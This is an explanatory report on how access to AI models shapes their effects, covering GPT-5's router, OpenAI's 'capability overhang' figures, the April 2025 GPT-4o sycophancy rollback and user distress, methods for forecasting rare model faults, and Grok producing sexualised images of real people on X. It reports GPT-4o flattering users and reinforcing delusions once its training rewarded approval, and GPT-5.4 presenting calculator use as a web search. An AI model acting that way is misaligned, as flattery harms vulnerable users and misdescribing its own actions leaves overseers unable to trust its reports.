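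GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, made this choice automatic. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that sends each request to one or the other. The choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the tools it needs and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on records of when users switch models by hand, which answers they prefer and whether the answers are correct. When users reach their usage limit, smaller versions of the models handle further requests.

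Three days later, Sam Altman posted that the share of people using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), who quoted the post, remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) similarly concluded that many people weren't making full use of AI.

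The figures are early, and some of the increase may have come from curiosity about a new product. They also count someone routed to the reasoning model once in a day the same as someone who used it for hours. Even so, the share of free users using reasoning models rose at least sevenfold within days, too quickly for people to have become much more skilled. Most of the change must have come from OpenAI's redesign, which no longer required users to choose the reasoning model themselves, something they had rarely done.

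### A modest gain and an unpopular withdrawal

GPT-5 was a moderate improvement over o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model. It scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 69.1% OpenAI had reported for o3 in April. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 with reasoning did better than o3 while producing 50% to 80% fewer tokens, and that its answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. Grace Huckins wrote in MIT Technology Review that o1 had been a major technological advance but GPT-5 was above all a refined product.

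A free user who had never opened the reasoning option would have compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. As with ChatGPT in 2022, the step was small for specialists and much larger for the public. But many people had a bad first impression because the router failed for part of launch day. Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, o3 and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. Some users had chosen different models for different jobs, and others had grown attached to GPT-4o. Within a day Altman promised to let paying Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o and to double their GPT-5 limits. The Decoder reported that OpenAI admitted misjudging demand for GPT-4o. The launch therefore increased access to reasoning but reduced access to older models.

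### Measuring the capability overhang

By early 2026 OpenAI had made the gap between availability and use a theme of its public policy. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published that January, defines the overhang as the gap between what the tools can do and how a typical user uses them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, instead compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. These two gaps can differ, since someone might use a reasoning model every day without getting much value from it.

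OpenAI measured use by counting reasoning tokens, which a model produces in its intermediate steps. A hard question usually needs more of them than an easy one, so OpenAI took a high count as a sign of advanced use. It included only Plus subscribers in this comparison because they all had the same access to reasoning models.

A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. If the same people were at the 95th percentile on both measures, they sent between two and three times as many messages as the typical subscriber and asked for more work in each. OpenAI employees used 15 times as many tokens per person as the typical subscriber.

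Among more than 70 countries, those at the top used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those at the bottom. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. A $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so Pakistanis who pay for one are probably unusually keen, as OpenAI acknowledges. Pakistan's high average therefore does not mean that Pakistanis in general use AI more deeply than the Dutch.

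A more basic problem is that the measure compares users with one another and not with what the models can do. If every subscriber used ChatGPT only to check spelling, the sevenfold gap might disappear, but the real overhang would be very large. If everyone doubled their use of reasoning, the ratio would stay the same. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy for this reason.

Token counts also measure the model's effort, which may be wasted. Guo and colleagues found that R1 sometimes reasoned at excessive length about simple questions. GPT-5 gave better answers than o3 with far fewer tokens, so someone who got more done after the switch could appear to be using AI less. Since August 2025, the count has depended on the router's decisions as well as the user's.

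The sample covers only Plus subscribers, so it leaves out the great majority of users, who pay nothing, and the programmers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan who may use the models most. OpenAI argues that the true gap is therefore larger than its estimate. That is likely, though OpenAI had a reason to emphasise it, because the document promotes a programme that helps governments adopt its products.

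OpenAI's figures for companies are easier to interpret because employers had already paid, so price can't explain why people hadn't tried a tool. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never used its data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Some may not have known about these tools, and others may have had no use for them.

OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. This doesn't show that other workers would save as much by using them, because people whose jobs suit these features are more likely to use them.

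### Whether the users or the product are to blame

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, attributed the gap mainly to how people work with AI. In a talk described in Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he said employees give chatbots tasks that are either too small, such as a simple search, or far too big. Semafor compared the situation to Betamax, a superior video format that failed to win enough users.

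The technology analyst Benedict Evans made the criticism more directly in *How will OpenAI compete?* He thought OpenAI talked about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacked clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many people want enough to keep using. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. He doubted that a better model would help someone who couldn't think of anything to ask, and expected new kinds of products to matter more.

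Evans's figures are weaker evidence of shallow use than he suggests. A thousand messages a year is almost three a day, so someone just below that limit could still use ChatGPT daily. Others in the same 80% may have joined in December or sent only ten messages all year. To support his claim that most people use it a couple of times a week at most, he would need figures on how often they return. The share of users who pay has also grown, to about one in twelve by autumn 2026.

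Altman's figures from August 2025 support part of each account. Many people had not been using a capability they already had access to, as OpenAI's idea of an overhang implies. But a change to the product got more of them to use it, which suggests that the old menu had been at fault, as Evans would expect. The figures do not show how much the extra reasoning helped, because the router could send a request to the slower model without the user wanting or noticing it.

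Growth since then is just as hard to attribute to one cause. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's programming tool Codex went from 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to about 8 million in mid-July, with more than a million using it for work other than software. Use of OpenAI's agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, rose about 2.5 times in the week after the release of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI launched a new product, ChatGPT Work, at about the same time, and Altman repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage use, so both could also have contributed to the growth.

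An experiment could separate these explanations better than token counts. OpenAI could give one group of users the router, a second group a short lesson in choosing a model, and a third group neither, then compare how well they completed their own tasks and whether they kept using reasoning models. If the lesson worked as well as the router, lack of knowledge would be the main obstacle. If people tried reasoning models and then stopped, Evans's explanation would look stronger.

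### Availability without use

Adding o3-mini to free ChatGPT was an accessibility increment even though hardly anyone used it on a typical day, because the term refers to who can use a capability, whether or not they do. The price fell to zero for hundreds of millions of people. Ease of use improved much less, since an option does little for people who don't know about it or understand it. Six months later, GPT-5's router made reasoning easier to use.

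For misuse, access to a model matters from the first day, even if few people use it. A criminal looking for the strongest free model needs only to find it, and a few people with downloaded weights can do harm. But developers find few faults in a feature that hardly anyone uses, and teachers and employers can't adjust to habits that people haven't yet formed. For iterative learning and most societal adaptation, the accessibility increment in free ChatGPT began to matter only when people used it, so the date a company makes a model available can be months too early as a starting point.

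## GPT-4o: faults that showed only under mass use

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it had started rolling the update back by 28 April. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The capability increment was small because the update added only modestly to what the model could do, and the accessibility increment was small because nobody gained new access to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT already had about 500 million weekly users, and the fault reached everyone on the default model within two days.

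OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributes the episode to too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### How the update passed its tests

The update was a new round of post-training, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

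A small shift in the weights of the reward signals can be enough to make training favor flattery. In an invented example, someone asks about a bad business plan. Honest criticism scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while flattery scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total and user ratings for the rest, honest criticism scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for 60%, flattery scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and training makes it more common.

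The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

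The only warning came from people who had talked to the model at length. Some expert testers told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI trusted the ratings over the testers' impressions. It later said this was the wrong call.

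OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, had a section against sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

### The rollback

Users noticed the problem at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

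OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was still sycophantic, though less so than the version people had complained about, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were the problem.

OpenAI also changed how it approves updates. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

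### Signs of distress among users

A more serious problem than the flattery people posted online had been developing in private conversations since at least March, when Altman and other executives received a series of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

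OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the company's first estimates of the problem's size. OpenAI had recently reported 800 million weekly users, as Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted in a commentary, so the percentages convert to numbers of people as follows.

| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
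|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people showed more than one sign, so adding the rows together would overcount them. The figures come from software that looks for signs in text, not from diagnoses, and its false alarms can outnumber its correct detections, as with the GPT-2 detectors.

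OpenAI does not give its detector's error rates in its post, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. If 0.02% of users, or 160,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught nine in ten of them but also flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 0.07% of users. If the detector instead raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the same 0.07% would mean that 1.1 million people showed signs. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. But that figure counts vulnerable people, most of whom would show no signs in a given week.

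OpenAI estimated that its October update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80% compared with the August version. On difficult cases, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the size of the improvement is also uncertain.

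The October 2025 figures appear to be OpenAI's latest published figures on how many users show these signs. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had improved a further 39% on safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases, but this measures the chatbot's answers, not the state of its users. If the old percentages still applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026, the numbers in the table would be 50% higher.

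### Whether the chatbot is a cause

Many people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, so OpenAI's figures alone cannot show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Later studies have looked for a causal link, mostly in medical records.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers patients treated for psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Three raters read the notes that mentioned AI and judged that 28 patients had "AI psychosis". In 64% of these cases, they thought AI had mainly amplified an existing condition by reinforcing distorted ideas. Of the 28 patients, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among the other patients whose notes mentioned AI.

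Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence, because 23 of the 40 months they searched fell after the release. Even a constant monthly rate would have put more than half of the cases in that period, and ChatGPT's audience was growing quickly.

Doctors may also have become more likely to write such cases down. PsyPost describes a Danish study that searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Entries about possibly harmful use increased over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that part of the increase probably reflected greater awareness among staff. He also thought many more cases had gone unrecorded.

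Illness could lead to heavy use, rather than the other way around. In the survey *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, people at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI several times a day. In research introduced in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely or unwell people used it more.

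The evidence is better on how a chatbot could make things worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, simulated users sent chatbots increasingly delusional messages, and the chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, especially when the user expressed them subtly. A more agreeable model therefore plausibly harms some vulnerable people, but nobody knows how many of the 560,000 would have been well without it. UCSF and Stanford University plan to study patients' chat logs, which could show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

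### The arithmetic of finding rare faults

If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it never appears in n independent conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a fault occurs with probability p in each conversation, a developer needs about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Rate of the fault | Conversations needed for a 95% chance | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Appearances a day in 100 million conversations |
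|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Almost 100% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in ten million | 30 million | 0.1% | 10 |

A developer could run 10,000 careful tests and still have a 99% chance of missing a fault that will affect a hundred conversations on the first day. The formula assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that someone recognises the fault when it appears. If people recognise it only a fraction d of the time, the number of tests needed rises to about 3/(pd).

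That second assumption failed in April 2025. The flattery was common, so the users in the A/B test must have seen plenty of it. But OpenAI was measuring approval, which flattery increases, so d was close to zero. A larger test of the same kind would only have made the company more confident. A few testers who paid attention to the model's manner noticed the problem after far fewer conversations.

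The severe harms were much rarer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. If these were all the cases among 500 million users, the rate would be one in ten million, and a developer would have to observe 30 million people to have a good chance of finding one. Reporters can't find every case, so the real number is surely higher, but a test with a few thousand people would still probably have missed them.

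### Forecasting faults from small samples

Developers can try to forecast rare faults before they appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), work done mostly at Anthropic, starts from the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that usually gets a safe answer may get a dangerous one once in ten thousand attempts. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. A test that records only whether one answer was safe doesn't measure it.

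The method estimates the elicitation probability of each request in a small test, then uses the ten highest to estimate how quickly the maximum rises as the number of requests grows. If q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, the method assumes that −log q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

In an invented example, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold step, it will be 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The developer would then expect the worst of 100,000 requests to produce the dangerous answer about 1.7% of the time, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

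Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and compared their forecasts with the results of much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was still about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a safety team, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

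The method is useful for judging whether a risk is negligible or serious, but it is too rough to set an exact limit on use. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the sample, whereas a popular chatbot may handle billions of requests. They also drew both samples from the same source, so they did not test what happens when the public's requests differ from the testers'. The developer also has to choose in advance which behaviour to measure, so OpenAI could have used the method to forecast severe sycophancy only if it had already been measuring sycophancy.

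Newer methods make rare faults more common and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes creating an unsafe version of a model, sampling harmful answers from it, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

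Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of the cases from the stage before, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But they generated the prompts artificially, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

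### What wide access taught OpenAI

The flattery in GPT-4o supports the argument for iterative learning. Hundreds of millions of people found in a weekend a flaw that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company fixed the worst of it within days. It could act quickly because users noticed the flaw and complained, and because OpenAI hosted the model and could replace it.

The distress was different because a person who believes that ChatGPT has revealed the secrets of the universe doesn't report a fault, and may give the answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI could not measure this problem until it began searching for it, months after the first emails. Someone still has to read what the search finds, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content.

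Reversing the change was also more than a technical task, because agreeable models can be good for business even when a company knows they carry risks. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI withdrew it in August. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

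OpenAI learned of these faults through harm to users who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and it had not announced the update beforehand. Some of the people who became ill or died might have done so even without ChatGPT, but wide access exposed them to a risk that OpenAI had not measured.

### Whether a smaller release would have been enough

OpenAI had already learned about emotional dependence from a much smaller group of users. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI companions, used the company's models through the API, and its users said they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model on these topics and found some replies disturbing. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had restricted open-ended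 chatbots, which limited what it could study, but a few companion apps were enough to reveal the basic problem.

Finding a rare fault takes the same number of conversations in a limited release as in a full one, but far fewer people run into it while the company is working out what to do. Suppose ChatGPT handles 100 million conversations a day and OpenAI gives an update to 1% of its users. The new version then handles a million conversations a day, and after three days it has a 95% chance of having shown a one-in-a-million fault. If OpenAI needs another four days to recognise the fault and remove the update, roughly the time it took in April, the fault would appear about four more times in the limited release, compared with about 400 more in a full release.

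Testing a new model on a small share of ChatGPT's users is also enough to detect most changes in users' wellbeing. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had doubled the rate. To detect a 10% increase in the rate, it would need about 2.4 million in each. Together, those two larger groups would still have been less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025, although errors in the detector would increase the number of people needed.

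However, testing with more users does not make up for testing over a shorter time. If dependence develops over three months, a week-long full release will not show it, but following a group of volunteers for that long might. The main advantage of the full release in April was that people knew they all had the same new model and could compare examples in public. Participants in an A/B test usually don't know that anything has changed. OpenAI's proposed alpha phase could allow some of that discussion, though the people who volunteer may be more confident and less vulnerable than the average user.

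A developer can also test a new model on old conversations without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, evaluates the method using about 1.3 million conversations. Its estimates of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's older tests did so in seven.

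That is encouraging, but Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The actual rate was 21 times their prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI can reduce.

Replaying conversations would suit a fault like the April flattery if OpenAI had a test for it, but it works less well for rare or slow harms. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it cannot show how a person's beliefs change over weeks of talking to the new model. It needs conversations from earlier wide access, and these may not resemble what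 people will ask of a much stronger system.

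## Grok on X: an old image-editing capability placed in a social network

In late 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress women and sometimes children in other people's pictures. Grok posted the altered images as public replies. The people harmed had only posted a photograph, whereas GPT-4o's flattery harmed people who had chosen to talk to it. Software had been able to make images like Grok's for years, so the Grok case is close to a pure accessibility increment.

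### Image abuse before Grok

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when making one still took some skill. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude let users make a fake nude just by uploading a photo of a clothed woman. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating. From 2022, image models with downloadable weights, such as Stable Diffusion, made fake nudes cheaper and more realistic. By 2023, Apple's and Google's app stores carried "nudifier" apps, and websites such as ClothOff sold the images for credits.

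Many people already used these services. MrDeepFakes, a website for fake pornography of real people, had 12 million monthly users in November 2023. In January 2024 a post with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift reportedly had 47 million views before it was removed. Some ClothOff users made images of minors, which led to lawsuits. Nobody had a good count of the victims, because a nudifier usually shows the result only to the person who uploaded the photograph.

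### What X made easier

Grok had been able to generate images since August 2024, and by May 2025 people were reporting that it would edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Musk, X's owner, then shared an image of himself in a bikini. Grok's output subsequently rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Musk's publicity may therefore explain part of the surge.

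Three of the changes made the capability easier to access. Users did not have to find a separate tool, a request as simple as "put her in a bikini" was enough, and the feature was free. Because the requests were public, other users also learned from them. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on how to word their requests.

The immediate audience made each image more harmful, because a reply appears where the woman and her followers will see it, but it did not help anyone make an image. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. That figure includes ordinary questions, since only about a quarter or more of the posts asked for images. In the rough formula for exposure, the audience increases what each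 use can do, even if the model stays the same.

The model had probably improved as well, because xAI had updated its image generation several times since 2024. Studies of the episode examined Grok's output without comparing older and newer versions, so they cannot show how much it improved. But nudifier websites could already produce full nudity, which was more explicit than most of what Grok posted on X. The capability increment over the best existing tools for this purpose was close to zero.

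### Counting the images

Four groups analysed the images that Grok posted on X. Bouchaud, of the nonprofit AI Forensics, used a Google model to sort 20,000 of them by clothing and apparent age, and checked 100 by hand. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of output for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results of the New York Times and CCDH analyses.

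| Source of estimate | Period | Images counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of the sample |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed people | 6,700 an hour, or 160,000 a day |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised women | At least 1.8 million, or 200,000 a day |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised women, men and children | 3.0 million, or 270,000 a day |

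The daily rates are fairly close, given that the groups used different definitions and dates. Bouchaud did not estimate a total, because the sample was whatever AI Forensics could collect.

None of the four counted nonconsensual images. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, so its total could include a woman's edit of her own beach picture. A study by a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin came closer to measuring consent. According to The Guardian, nearly three-quarters of the roughly 500 posts in it asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. The sample is too small and specific to apply its percentage to three million images, but it suggests that consensual edits were not the main use.

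CCDH scaled up 101 images in its sample to reach its estimate of about 23,000 for children. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. An OpenAI model first sorted the images, and Red Hot Cyber reports that staff then checked every image of a child by hand. That check removed false positives but could not recover images the model had missed. Bouchaud found only 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size, though that sample came mostly from earlier days and the definition was different.

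Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is CCDH's central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH was counting sexualised images of children, which is not a legal category. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. CCDH's figure does not directly contradict him, because it includes images of children in bikinis.

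However, all four estimates leave out images people made privately on Grok's website and app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the website and app produced far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics researchers were still finding images made with xAI's generator that showed people they suspected were minors.

### How X and governments responded

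X first restricted the feature on 9 January, when it limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Anyone could still use an "Edit image" button or the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop came before the announcement, so X had probably added some safeguards earlier.

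The New York Times found that under the restrictions Grok mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. It also found that the restrictions did not apply to the Grok app or website, where xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers by 19 March. In June people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes of famous women.

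Governments reacted within days. French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three had restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI had added or promised safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

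Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Among other things, it is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover images that a chatbot generates for one user.

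Final decisions have been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows the case still open with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content so that it could finish sooner. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle points out that X had published three annual risk reports under EU law without assessing Grok in any of them. Canada's privacy commissioner, however, found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

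The episode also led to new law. The EU was already amending its AI Act when the images spread, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the parliament's lead negotiator on the amendments with adding a ban on nudifiers. The European Parliament approved the rules in June, and they took effect on 2 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A general image generator remains legal if it has adequate safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

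The ban applies to realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activities, so it may not cover the images that prompted it, such as an edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini. Canadian lawmakers addressed this problem in spring 2026 by amending a criminal bill to include AI-generated and "nearly nude" images.

### Compared with the years before

X restricted the feature 11 days after introducing it, and the EU ban applied about 11 months later. The United States passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime, nearly six years after DeepNude appeared in 2019. Britain passed a law against creating them in 2025 but did not bring it into force until Grok became a scandal. On 12 January the government said it would do so that week and would also ban nudifiers.

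These dates exaggerate Grok's effect, because governments in 2026 were building on earlier work. Ofcom and the European Commission were using laws passed years earlier, Britain had already enacted its new offence, and the EU had a suitable bill in progress. Campaigners and victims of older tools had contributed to that work. Grok probably brought the last steps forward by months or a few years.

The response has also been weaker against the older tools. For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) and Benjamin Shultz tested the ten most-visited nudifier websites and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. None refused a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. The usual safeguard was a box that users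 ticked to say they had consent.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that appeared to be down operated under Estonian law. A first-day test is weak evidence of how well enforcement will eventually work. The Commission had only just asked Apple, Google and Meta how they kept nudifiers off their services, and its guidelines on the ban were still a draft.

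But there are reasons to expect slow progress. At least two of the websites sent photographs to what they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If regulators close a website, its operator can run the same model elsewhere. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, add that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. They searched 200 such sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found results linking 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, were in manipulated images then online. The sites had placed links to nudifiers on pages about another 22.

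### Whether the response needed the release

One reading is that mass access forced governments to act on a problem they had long neglected. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) describes how the abuse moved from less visible parts of the internet to a mainstream platform. Politicians could see it there and hold one company responsible. ClothOff's owner is registered in the British Virgin Islands, whereas X had Paris offices that investigators could search and enough revenue to make it worth fining.

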